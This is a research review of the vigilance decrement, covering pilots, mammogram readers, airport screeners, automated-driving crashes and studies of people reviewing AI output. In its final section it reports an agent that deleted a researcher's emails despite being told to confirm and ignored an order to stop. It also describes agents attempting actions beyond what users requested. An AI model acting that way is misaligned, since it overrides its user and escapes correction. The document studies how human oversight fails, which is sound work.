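Most of these participants were students or other volunteers with a few minutes' practice. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) observed 16 working airline pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full-motion Boeing 747 simulator. Each pilot acted as the monitoring pilot, whose duties include calling out altitudes as the aircraft climbs or descends towards its assigned level. The pilots missed 35 of 142 required callouts, or 25%.

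Performance did not decline significantly from the first callout of a flight segment to the third. However, segments averaged only 16.5 minutes. The researchers also recorded only about 47 callouts at each position, too few to reliably detect a drop of ten percentage points, the average that Teichner found in laboratory studies. The result is better evidence that experienced monitors miss things from the start than that time has no effect on them.

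Pilots missed many of the callouts because of interruptions. They made 82% of callouts when they were only monitoring, but 42% when they were also talking or operating equipment. They did not seem to time these activities around the callouts, and may not have been able to, since some involved answering air traffic control.

About every two minutes, the experimenters asked the pilots what they were thinking about. In 36% of their answers, the pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight. Such thoughts were as common at the beginning of a segment as later on. Casner and Schooler suggest that novices in laboratory experiments take time to learn how rarely a task needs their attention, whereas pilots already know and can let their minds wander immediately.

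Off-task thoughts were linked to missed callouts during arrivals but not during approaches. During arrivals, when one altitude to watch followed directly after another, pilots made 91% of callouts when they next reported on-task thoughts and 68% when they next reported off-task thoughts. During approaches, which included pauses between altitude changes, they made 70% of callouts when they next reported on-task thoughts and 92% when they next reported off-task thoughts. Pilots did most of their daydreaming during the pauses. This looks more like choosing when to pay attention than failing to control it, although the approach figures come from only 36 callouts.

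Pilots' assigned role also affected how often their minds wandered. With the cockpit automation at its highest level, both the flying pilot and the monitoring pilot had little to do but supervise it. Pilots reported off-task thoughts in 21% of answers when they were responsible for flying and 41% when they were responsible for monitoring. People who only have to check someone else's work may feel less involved in it, even if the two tasks are nearly the same.

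The callouts were expected actions, not responses to rare faults, and a pilot who knew the altitude could still forget to make one. Casner and Schooler could not link 12 of the 35 misses to interruptions or wandering thoughts. Their study therefore shows how often trained pilots omit a routine check under observation, but not how often they would detect automation failures.

### Failure rates and stakes outside the simulator

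In the experiments, the simulated automation failed between 2 and 96 times an hour, far more often than an operator would accept from a real system. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could limit performance even when automation was at least 99% reliable, but their own participants encountered a failure within minutes of starting. Trust built over months of faultless operation may have a stronger effect than a two-hour experiment can produce.

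Testing realistic failure rates requires many people. Suppose 80% of monitors would catch a failure early in a session and 60% would catch the same failure late. A researcher who gave each person a single failure would need about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If 70% would catch the late failure, she would need nearly 300 in each group. She would also need long sessions without failures if she wanted participants to trust the system before it failed.

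Driving studies can be hard to compare with classic vigilance experiments. In *From Mackworth’s clock to the open road*, Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016) checked 69 vigilance tasks from 39 driving publications for 18 features of classic experiments, such as rare signals among frequent non-signals. Tasks that consisted of normal driving had an average of 36% of these features, compared with 64% for tasks that researchers added to driving, such as responding to an unrelated signal.

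Researchers reported how often signals occurred for only 21% of the normal driving tasks, so readers often cannot tell whether a driver missed a hazard because hazards were rare or because the driver had been at the wheel for a long time. Other traffic was present in 91% of the normal driving tasks on real roads but in only 48% of those in simulators. Traffic can hide a hazard, but it also gives a driver something to watch, so vigilance could decline more or less on an empty simulated road than on a busy highway.

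A participant in a simulator also risks nothing by missing a hazard. Real danger might make people try harder, although the pilots had professional reasons to do well, with experimenters watching, and still missed a quarter of their callouts. But people have more distractions outside a simulator. In their second driving study, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton took away participants' phones and watches before the drive, which ruled out the kind of distraction involved in the Tempe crash. Their participants had nothing else to look at, and drivers in their own cars may monitor the road less well.

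## Records of working monitors and accident investigations

Some psychologists doubt that people whose job is monitoring lose vigilance in the same way as laboratory volunteers and simulator drivers, who keep watch because a researcher has asked them to. Robert Mackie argued in 1987 that the operational evidence for a vigilance decrement was weak. In 2013 Peter Hancock called the decrement iatrogenic, the medical term for harm caused by treatment, because he thought experimenters produce the decline they set out to measure by imposing a dull task on unwilling observers. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, take him to mean that the decrement comes entirely from the conditions designed to measure it.

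If Hancock is right, experts who chose their work and control its pace should show little or no vigilance decrement. His argument still allows for one in jobs where employers assign dull tasks that people cannot slow down or leave.

### How little field evidence there is

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the medical research database Medline. They knew of only four that had tested for it in real work, two of them with radar operators. A 1944 Royal Air Force report described a drop in detection after 30 minutes among operators searching for submarines and after 45 minutes among those searching for aircraft. It gave few details of its methods and did not state how many operators took part. In 1995, researchers mixed simulated aircraft into the live displays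 of 16 operators at NORAD, the North American air defence command, and found no decrement, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one.

Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, consider the decrement well established at work. They cite a review that found performance declined within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding settings, with effect sizes often above 0.70. They infer from these effect sizes that time on task alone accounts for most of the variation in performance.

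That inference goes too far. The measure they quote, partial eta squared, normally excludes stable differences between people when researchers test the same people repeatedly, as does the effect size in the 1995 meta-analysis. Partial eta squared can therefore be very high even if the loss is small. Sharpe and colleagues accept that laboratory findings don't always carry over to work, and that experienced operators can sometimes compensate. The two groups may also define real work differently, since a study can test trained lifeguards when they aren't guarding anyone.

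### Reversing the order of breast-screening cases

The largest field test took place in the English breast-screening programme, where two specialists, known as readers, examine each woman's mammograms. Both readers usually work through a batch of about 35 women in the same order. If both become less vigilant during a batch, the women at the end get two poor readings. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested whether the programme would find more cancers if the second reader worked through the batch in reverse.

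The trial ran for about a year at each of 46 screening centres and included 1,194,147 women and 360 readers. For each of 37,688 batches, software randomly assigned the two readers to work in the same order or in opposite orders. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.2 fewer cancers per thousand women with opposite orders to 0.4 more. Opposite orders also made no clear difference to how many women the centres recalled for further tests, or to how often the two readers disagreed.

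This comparison is a weak test of whether readers have a vigilance decrement, because the second reader catches most of what the first one misses. Suppose each reader detects 90% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 80% in the second, and their misses are independent. If they read in the same order, they would both miss 1% of cancers in the first half and 4% in the second, or 2.5% on average. If they read in opposite orders, they would both miss 2% throughout. Switching to opposite orders would therefore catch only one more cancer in 200, or about one for every 20,000 women screened. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of one cancer per 2,000 women, so a substantial decrement in each reader could have gone unnoticed.

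Each reader's results by position in the batch are more direct evidence. The odds that the first reader would detect a cancer were 1.3% lower at the 40th case than at the first, with a confidence interval from 7% lower to 5% higher. Reading 40 cases takes 20 to 30 minutes, and in laboratory studies most of the loss has usually occurred by then. If readers had lost ten percentage points from a starting hit rate of about 80%, as Teichner's laboratory average would suggest, they would have detected about an eighth fewer cancers by the end. These data make a loss that large very unlikely.

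Readers became less willing to report something suspicious as they worked through a batch, although they found about as many cancers. They wanted to recall 6.4% of women at the first position in the batch and 4.6% at the 40th.

### Longer reading sessions

Readers often go straight from one batch to the next, so a decline might appear only after several batches. In a 2024 analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the time of each decision to join batches that a reader had examined with no break of 20 minutes or more. They followed performance over up to 200 cases, which takes most readers more than two hours. They also added cancers that doctors diagnosed from symptoms within three years of screening. Of the 1,069,566 women included, 8,761 had cancer detected at screening and 2,046 had it diagnosed later.

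| Position since last break | Women the reader wanted to recall | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th case | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th case | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

These figures come from a statistical model that adjusts for the women's ages and screening histories, so they differ from the trial's raw rates. Neither the number of cancers detected nor the share of cancers detected changed significantly with position. Readers got faster and recalled fewer healthy women. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the first and last recall rates would be about 28,400 recalls.

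The researchers concluded that readers had no significant vigilance decrement. They report a confidence interval for how much the odds of detection change with every five cases. Extended to 100 cases, the interval runs from a fall of about 11% to a rise of about 2%. Over 200 cases, it runs from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 3%. The evidence against a large decrement is therefore strong for the first half hour or so and weaker for a session of several hours.

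A Norwegian study of 610,104 women and 148 radiologists did find a small fall in cancer detection. As Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe it, after 100 cases radiologists detected 0.2 fewer cancers per thousand women (a fall of about 5%) and made 10 fewer false-positive recalls per thousand (a fall of 19%). A 5% fall in detection is well within the English confidence interval, so the two sets of results conflict less than their conclusions do. The Norwegian researchers had no data on missed cancers. They also could not rule out that radiologists had left difficult cases until later, or that higher-risk women tended to come early in a session.

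The English team could check for some of these problems. The trial had reversed the order of many batches, so the same women appeared early for one reader and late for the other. Recall rates and reading times fell in both orders, so differences between the women could not explain the change. The pattern also held when the researchers compared only sessions above a given length, so it was probably not caused by fast readers with low recall rates staying longer.

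### Stricter readers who miss few extra cancers

In a signal detection analysis of the English data, the criterion became stricter during a session, while sensitivity (d′) did not fall. This agrees with the recent laboratory studies that found shifts in criterion and little loss of sensitivity. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain this pattern with a model that Wolfe and colleagues developed for rare targets, in which people require more evidence before reporting a target and also stop searching sooner.

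A reader who adopts a stricter criterion for recall normally detects fewer cancers, and how many fewer depends on her starting criterion. At the beginning of a session, an English reader would recall about 47 women in every thousand, of whom about 8 would have cancer. By the 200th case she would recall about 32. Most of the women she no longer recalled were healthy, and if she had been recalling them on minimal signs, she could stop doing so and miss few cancers. Norwegian readers may have had less room to become stricter without missing cancers. They also read faster, and the Norwegian analysis attributed 17% of the fall in detected cancers to increasing speed. Differences in the women screened and in how often they attended could also explain part of the contrast between the two countries.

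Breaks partly reversed the shift. Readers' recall rate started at about 5% after a break of at least eight hours, or 4.7% when shorter breaks were included, then fell again. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, had already found that seven readers at one centre recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. According to expectancy theory, people adopt a stricter criterion because they learn that signals are rarer than they thought. That explanation is hard to believe for readers who examine at least 5,000 cases a year and have long known how rare cancer is.

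The results support part of Hancock's objection. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues noted in 2016 that people who read test sets of X-rays in a laboratory had shown something like a vigilance decrement, whereas readers in the screening programme did not. The programme's readers were responsible for real patients. They could also look at each image for as long as they needed and decide when to rest, and any cancer stayed on the screen until they moved on.

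Someone supervising a moving car or a fast stream of alerts lacks several of those advantages. The readers were also qualified specialists, and their centres audited their results, so the findings may not apply to a new employee who checks documents without feedback. The trial did not record how many breaks readers took outside the software or how tired they felt.

Missed cancers are also hard to count. Some of the 2,046 cancers diagnosed after screening had probably grown since the mammogram, so no reader could have detected them. Other cancers are missing from the count because the woman moved abroad or the cancer registry failed to report them. If these errors were equally common at every position in a session, they would make a real decline harder to see but would not create a false one.

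Time at work can affect performance even where time within a reading session does not. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of 10 trainee radiologists on shifts of more than 10 hours. Later review found major errors in 2% of their reports from the last two hours and 1% of their earlier ones. In a study of 2.9 million examinations, major discrepancies were also more common on longer shifts and later in shifts. These records do not separate the effects of monitoring from those of tiredness, workload and time of day.

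### Airport screeners and the 20-minute rule

European Union rules require airport security screeners to take a break or switch to a different task after 20 minutes of examining X-ray images of passengers' bags. An airport security expert told Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues that the limit probably came from vigilance research, not from studies of baggage screening (*Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, 2023).

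Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found no clear empirical basis for the 20-minute limit on continuous screening. They had screeners examine simulated cabin bags for 60 minutes, either continuously or with 10-minute breaks after every 20 minutes. Performance did not fall in either group, but the screeners who worked continuously reported more distress.

Airport screening software inserts prerecorded images of weapons and other threats into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener catches each one. Researchers can use these records to calculate a hit rate without knowing which real bags were dangerous.

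Meuter and Lacherez (2016) used such records to study sessions of up to 30 minutes. Buser and colleagues report that time had no effect overall, but that the hit rate fell over the session when screeners examined more than 5.4 images a minute. At that pace, it was 94% at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. Screeners were missing about twice as many planted threats by the end, and most of the increase came after 20 minutes, when the EU rule would have required them to stop.

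Buser and colleagues then obtained permission to let screeners at an international airport exceed the limit. In a four-month study, 22 screeners could work for up to 60 minutes, while 19 others kept to about 20. All worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint and had at most 20 seconds to judge each bag. The two groups examined 436,512 images in 2,376 sessions.

| | Up to 60 minutes allowed | About 20 minutes |
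|---|---|---|
| Average session | 34.7 minutes | 20.8 minutes |
| Planted threats detected | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Bags sent for a manual search | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Average decision time | 3.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

The groups' performance did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Within the longer sessions, screeners became faster and sent fewer bags for a search as time passed. Their hit rate fell clearly only when they had examined many images per minute.

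In the researchers' model, a screener whose workload is one standard deviation above average would detect about 84% of planted threats at the average time on task and 81% when time on task is one standard deviation longer. At an average workload, the estimated hit rate falls by about one percentage point over the same interval, which could be due to chance. At a low workload, it rises slightly.

Buser and colleagues suggest that busy screeners speed up to save effort, and that they detect fewer threats as a result. Rushing could also be part of the reason a screener's workload was high, because the researchers measured workload as the number of images she had examined per minute since the session began. If rushing also made her miss threats, high workload would appear to cause misses that really came from rushing. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by controlling how quickly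 the bags arrived.

Workload was high for only about 15% of the images. Differences between screeners accounted for 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rate as time on task, workload, time of day and day of the study combined. Managers at this airport would probably gain more by finding and helping the weakest screeners than by shortening everyone's sessions. Buser and colleagues recommended that other airports repeat the study, and thought sessions of 30 to 40 minutes might then be reasonable.

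### Who keeps watching, and which threats count

The study group could stop whenever they felt tired, which may have hidden some of the decline. For example, ten screeners might each detect 86% of planted threats at the start. If five of them fall to 76% after 40 minutes and stop, while the other five continue at 86%, the hit rate at 50 minutes will be the same as at the start, even though half of the screeners got worse. This effect was probably modest in the airport study, since screeners ended only 129 of their 1,170 sessions for reasons of their own. But the results apply to people who can leave, and hit rates might be lower if an employer made everyone stay for an hour. Fifteen of the screeners answered a survey and said that, on average, it became hard to continue after about 39 minutes.

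Breast-screening readers also chose when to stop. Comparing sessions of a similar length removes permanent differences between quick and slow readers, but it cannot show how a reader would have performed if she had continued on a day when she stopped.

Planted threats also differ from real ones. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention an undercover test in which US airport staff missed more than 70% of mock weapons and explosives, compared with about 15% of planted images in the European airport study. The gap shows that a hit rate for one set of test items can be a poor guide to another. It isn't evidence that European screeners miss most real weapons, because the undercover testers may have hidden their items well and they tested a different country's security.

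Buser and colleagues also could not establish whether screeners became stricter or lost sensitivity. They knew how many bags screeners rejected, but not how many of those bags contained a prohibited item, so they could not calculate a false alarm rate.

### What the Tempe crash shows about monitoring

Supervisors of automated vehicles have less control over their work than screeners or radiologists, because the car sets the pace and a hazard can become unavoidable within seconds of appearing. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe killed a pedestrian after driving itself for about 19 minutes. The crash might therefore seem a good example of a vigilance decrement.

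According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator placed her phone at the bottom of the centre console at the start of the trip and looked away from the road for long periods throughout it. This gives little support to the reading that her attention faded after 15 minutes of careful watching. Investigators also ruled out tiredness, drugs, alcohol and inexperience with the system as factors in her performance.

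The Tempe operator may have learned from her earlier, uneventful trips, which Green emphasizes, that looking at a phone was safe. That belief would have come from how rarely problems occurred and from trust built up over many shifts, so a break every 20 minutes might not have changed it. The Tempe evidence fits the NTSB's explanation of distraction and automation complacency better than it fits a decline in vigilance within one watch.

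The board named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause, but it also criticized how Uber had designed the job. When Uber's software calculated, 1.2 seconds before impact, that a crash was unavoidable, it did not apply emergency braking and left the response to the operator. Uber had also set Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to switch off while the experimental system was driving. Both choices removed protection that would still have worked while the operator was looking elsewhere.

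Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB found that this change gave the remaining operator more to do and took away a backup. A camera in the car filmed the operator, so managers could have discovered that she was using her phone, but they rarely checked the recordings. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and began to monitor operators' attention as they drove.

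### Official findings in 2026

The NTSB returned to the subject in March 2026, at a hearing on two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free highway driving system. One was the San Antonio crash described in the first section. The other happened in Philadelphia eight days later, in March 2024, when a Ford hit two stationary vehicles and a passing one, killing two people. Skores (2026) reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered away. Investigators found that both drivers had relied too heavily on the automation.

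The Philadelphia driver was also speeding, intoxicated and using a phone. Any of these could have made the driver miss the stopped vehicles, so the crash is weak evidence about reliance on automation by itself and no evidence about time on task. Ford pointed out that investigators had found no defect in the system. The board still criticized Ford's driver monitoring, which had failed to catch drivers looking away, and called for stronger federal standards.

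NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told the hearing that drivers with such systems switched on are much more likely than others to look at phones or infotainment screens, according to the Associated Press' *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*. Automation could cause this by making it feel safe to look away. But drivers who already want to send a message might switch the automation on first, which would produce the same difference even if automation changed nobody's habits. Comparing the same drivers on similar roads, with the system available on randomly chosen days, would separate these explanations.

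A crash in an automated car may also have nothing to do with monitoring. In Texas, a Tesla ran into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, so it would be a mistake to count the crash as a missed automation failure.

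### Why crash reports cannot give a rate

Investigators can often reconstruct a single crash in far more detail than researchers can record thousands of ordinary monitoring shifts, including where the operator was looking, what the system detected and which safeguards were missing. But they start from crashes, so they don't see the trips on which an equally inattentive operator met no hazard or looked up in time.

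Crash reports alone aren't enough to tell whether crash risk rises over time, as would be expected from a vigilance decrement, because calculating risk also requires records of uneventful driving. Suppose investigators examine 100 crashes and find that 60 happened after the automation had been driving for more than 20 minutes. If 60% of all automated driving time also comes after the first 20 minutes, the risk per minute is the same in both periods. If only 30% does, the risk per minute is three and a half times as high in the later period.

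Even that comparison would need care, because people take long and short trips on different roads and at different times of day. The crash data are also incomplete. US federal rules do not require partial automation systems to record data during a crash. According to Skores, the NTSB warned that manufacturers therefore often cannot properly report crashes involving this technology.

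## Controlled studies of people checking AI output

Few experiments have tested whether people who check text, code and decisions from AI systems miss more errors as a session goes on. The closest tracked judgements of AI-written material over short sessions, and none of them tested reviewers over a long session with known AI errors. Most controlled studies instead compare outputs, labels or interfaces, which can show how trust or the difficulty of an error affects detection, but not how detection changes over time.

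### Three kinds of checking

A person can check an AI system's work by watching it act, approving or refusing each action, or reading a finished product such as a code change.

| | Classic watch | Watching an agent live | Approving short items | Reading long outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the pace | The display | The agent | The reviewer, if the agent waits | The reviewer |
| Events to inspect | About 5 to 40 a minute | Varies, often in bursts | Several a minute | Several an hour |
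| Response to every item | No | No | Yes | Yes, at the end |
| Error defined in advance | Yes | Rarely | Partly | Rarely |
| Prevalence | Low and set by the experimenter | Unknown, probably low | Unknown | Low per line, higher per document |
| Feedback | Usually none | When a failure becomes visible | Rare | Late, from tests or users |

In an experiment in Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. In another experiment, in *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers spent an average of six to ten minutes on each task with a hidden defect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) mentions hundreds of prompts in a session, so heavy users of coding agents may face many more decisions than Yan's participants did.

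Live watching is the closest to a radar watch. The agent sets the pace, the person usually does nothing, and a wrong action may be over before she reacts. Yan describes an agent that began deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox, even though she had told it to confirm first, and kept going when she told it to stop. Because of these similarities, laboratory findings about fast, brief and irregular signals should apply to live watching. The length of the signal is the time the person has before the action takes effect, even if a record of it stays in the log long afterward. If an agent drafts a bad email and waits, the signal is something like Adams's 20-second signals. If it sends the email immediately, the signal is more like the brief pauses of Jane Mackworth's clock.

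Security analysts who watch a console for signs of an intrusion do similar work. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* argues that the console protects a network only as well as the analysts can stay attentive to it. Someone supervising an agent may also be doing other work. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, people did a driving task while responding to some symbols and ignoring others for about 12 minutes. Their performance still declined, and how soon the decline began depended on the measure, especially when symbols came quickly.

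But these findings apply only to people who watch the system as it works, and developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely did. They gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, then reviewed the result. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) gave people a "watch mode" in which they could observe, approve or veto an agent's actions, but it studied how they interpreted the agent's behaviour on manipulative interfaces and when they wanted to intervene.

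Approving short items differs from a radar watch because every item needs an answer. The agent waits if the reviewer's attention lapses, so a lapse does harm only if she answers anyway, and then she will probably press "approve", her usual answer. In one version of Grier and colleagues' factory task, students similarly pressed a key for every good part, and detection still fell. Breast-screening readers and airport screeners, who also answer every item, flagged fewer items as they worked but showed no clear overall loss of detection. Approval rates may therefore rise during a session even if reviewers miss few extra errors.

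People who check AI output probably also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a field experiment, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people who labelled items missed a larger share of targets as targets became rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that more accurate AI could make checking harder because the remaining errors are rarer. This is a reasonable inference from research on visual search, but the paper supports it with argument and simulation and did not test reviewers.

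Reviewing long outputs has the least in common with a clock test. An error in a document, like a cancer on a mammogram, is still there after a brief lapse in attention. Mackworth's participants also knew exactly what a double jump was, whereas someone reading a code change has to work out which of many possible mistakes it might contain. If a 500-line change has one wrong line, the prevalence of errors is 100% counted by document and 0.2% counted by line.

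Reading AI output also takes effort. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased people's workload when they were trying to understand code, regardless of the code's size or their experience. The paper attributes this to their having to follow the code and also compare the AI's account with their own understanding. Boredom is therefore a less likely cause of missed errors here than in uneventful monitoring, although long concentration could still tire people. *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020) called it an open empirical question whether vigilance findings extend to demanding office work at all, and there is still little direct evidence.

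### Performance over a session

*Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports the clearest fall in accuracy. Participants read short news texts, some written by people and some by seven language models, and judged whether each was human or machine-written and whether it was real or fake. Their accuracy at detecting fake news fell from 71.2% over the first ten texts to 60.9% over the 21st to 30th, while their accuracy at judging who had written the text stayed at about 56%. The median judgement took 34 seconds, so 30 texts would take about 17 minutes. The decline in fake-news detection appears about as large as Teichner's laboratory average and at least as fast.

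The early and late figures, however, come from largely different groups of people. Loth and colleagues collected 2,438 judgements from 504 participants, fewer than five each. If everyone made at least one, no more than 96 people can have reached the 21st text. Those who continued may have been worse at the task from the start, which would produce a fall even if nobody's performance changed. The researchers call the trend exploratory and leave an analysis that accounts for dropouts to future work. Their figures also don't separate hits from false alarms, so participants may have become less willing to call a text fake rather than less able to recognize one. The steady accuracy on authorship means little, because it was already so close to the 50% expected from guessing that it had almost no room to decline.

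*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) avoided the problem of dropouts by dividing each judge's session into thirds. Judges saw pairs of texts from two groups of writers and picked the one they thought was human. They chose the text from the control group in 45.87% of early pairs, 45.74% of middle pairs and 46.03% of late ones. This direct test found no change over time, but judges' choices were close to chance throughout, so their performance had little room to decline. They were also choosing between texts rather than looking for a mistake.

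Reviewers might tire before they start missing more errors. *When Help Hurts*, a summary in the CHI 2026 map, describes an experiment by Fan and colleagues in which 60 people did three Python tasks, with various kinds of AI assistance or none. The assistance lowered workload and improved the code. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* reported higher workload, perhaps because its participants were only trying to understand code, not produce it. Stress and fatigue still rose from task to task in Fan and colleagues' experiment, and checking and repairing AI suggestions explained part of the rise. The summary doesn't report how many AI errors participants caught in each task, and fatigue is not a substitute for that measure because people can feel worse without missing more, as the airport screeners did.

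A direct test of whether detection falls during a session would be feasible for short items and expensive for long ones. Suppose 100 reviewers each work for two hours, and 5% of the items they check contain a planted error. If each reviewer checks two short items a minute, together they will see about 600 errors an hour. A fall in detection from 80% in the first hour to 70% in the second would then be about four times the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. If each reviewer checks eight code changes an hour, together they will see only about 40 errors an hour, and the same fall would be about the size of the standard error. The researchers would need many more reviewers, or would have to plant so many errors that the work no longer resembled ordinary review.

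*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes an easier way to detect waning attention, which is to look for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Practice can produce the same pattern, so researchers would need to check the measure against errors that reviewers missed.

### Approving an agent's actions

In Yan's experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

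The 34 people who approved every action themselves allowed 40.3% of the seven excessive actions and blocked about 6% of the necessary ones. If blocking an excessive action counts as a hit, their d′ was about 1.8, which is far better than chance, and their criterion was about 0.66, which indicates a bias towards approval.

Not all of these approvals were lapses. Thirty of the 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but many users would welcome. Participants approved the other six excessive actions 32% of the time. A participant may disagree with the experimenter about whether an action is excessive, which doesn't happen with a double jump on a clock.

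The experiment was also a weak test of whether people miss more excessive actions when such actions are rarer, as the prevalence effect predicts. A second group of 44 people saw only the ten actions that an AI model had referred to them. Seven of those ten were excessive, compared with seven in 18 for the first group. The second group should therefore have missed fewer, but it approved 46.1% of the excessive actions, slightly more than the first group did. However, excessive actions were common in both groups, and the second group had little chance to learn how common they were in only ten decisions. Its members may also have assumed that the model had already dealt with anything serious.

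A third group set standing rules in advance, and most chose to be asked. They saw about 11 prompts each and approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that reached them, so seeing fewer prompts did not make people stricter. This comparison is less reliable, because some participants had already banned the kinds of action they most disliked, and Yan recruited part of this group separately after the random assignment. None of the groups can show the usual vigilance decrement, because even those who approved every action spent less than two and a half minutes on their decisions.

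### Hidden defects in AI-written code

*Looks Fine to Me* followed 36 people through a longer session. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, and one that visibly failed them. The researchers varied the order between participants and told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. In one task, the agent calculated what members owed but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could find this defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

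Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. Most failures happened despite extra checking. Participants went beyond the compulsory checks on 65 of the 71 tasks, but they examined a risk that mattered for the task on only 40. They produced evidence of the defect on 35, recognized it on 30 and fixed it on 26. They fixed two more defects by other routes.

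Participants' confidence ratings gave almost no indication of whether they had left a defect in place. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not. They also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others, with a larger share of that time spent not typing (62% against 43%). These differences may reflect careful reading, but some of the extra time was probably spent repairing the defect after finding it.

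Eye movements did not reliably indicate whether participants had succeeded. Overall, participants' eyes settled on fewer points per minute during successful tasks, but among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, they settled on more. Heart and breathing measures did not distinguish success from failure, although arousal gradually declined over the session.

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, while their arousal fell. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but they recognized the defect more often. They had seen their results between rounds, so learning or suspicion could have outweighed any vigilance decrement. The study also provides no evidence about how people check for rare defects, because two of every three solutions began with a defect.

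The study does provide some evidence about trust. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. One success may have been enough to restore their trust, which would fit what one person said in an earlier interview study for the same paper: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

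That comparison is fragile because only six people contributed the 11 tasks, and one more repair would have doubled their repair rate. These participants had also been working longer, since a silent defect that follows both a visible failure and a correct solution must come last in a round of three tasks. Across all task orders, participants were about as likely to fix a silent defect before the visible failure as after it. If a failure does make people check more carefully, the effect seems to be brief.

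Experts also miss many errors when errors are common. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had made about a quarter of the ratings wrong. They clearly disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of errors of two points on the rating scale, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. These results don't isolate the effects of time on task, rarity of errors or trust in the AI, but they show how low detection can be before any of these makes it worse. Better displays may not improve detection much. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find errors in an agent's record faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

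### Confident predictions and AI labels

A reviewer who trusts an AI system may put less effort into checking it. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this with online fact-checkers, whom they paid partly to encourage accuracy. Participants judged whether statements were true, and some saw an AI system's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. These estimates were calibrated, so about 95% of the statements given a 95% probability were true.

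Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this had only a small effect on the quality of their own judgement. Their larger mistake was to rely on the AI too little. When it was very confident, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to participants' overconfidence in their own reading of the evidence rather than distrust of the AI. They estimate that errors in combining that reading with the AI's output caused at least 7.7% of wrong answers.

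The experiment is relevant to trust because people's effort varied with the AI's confidence from one statement to the next. It also suggests that putting in less effort can be sensible when the AI is usually right. The best arrangement found was to accept the AI's answer when it was confident and give people only the uncertain cases.

Such an arrangement would also change how often checkers encounter errors. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 statements. It is confident about 800, of which 2% are wrong, and uncertain about the other 200, of which 30% are wrong. Someone who checks everything will encounter errors in 7.6% of the statements, while someone who checks only the uncertain ones will encounter errors in 30%. The higher rate should make her less likely to miss errors, but nobody will look for the 16 errors among the confident statements. People also have less to add when the AI is better.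 Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the older GPT-4o in their task, the best mix of human and AI decisions would barely beat the AI alone.

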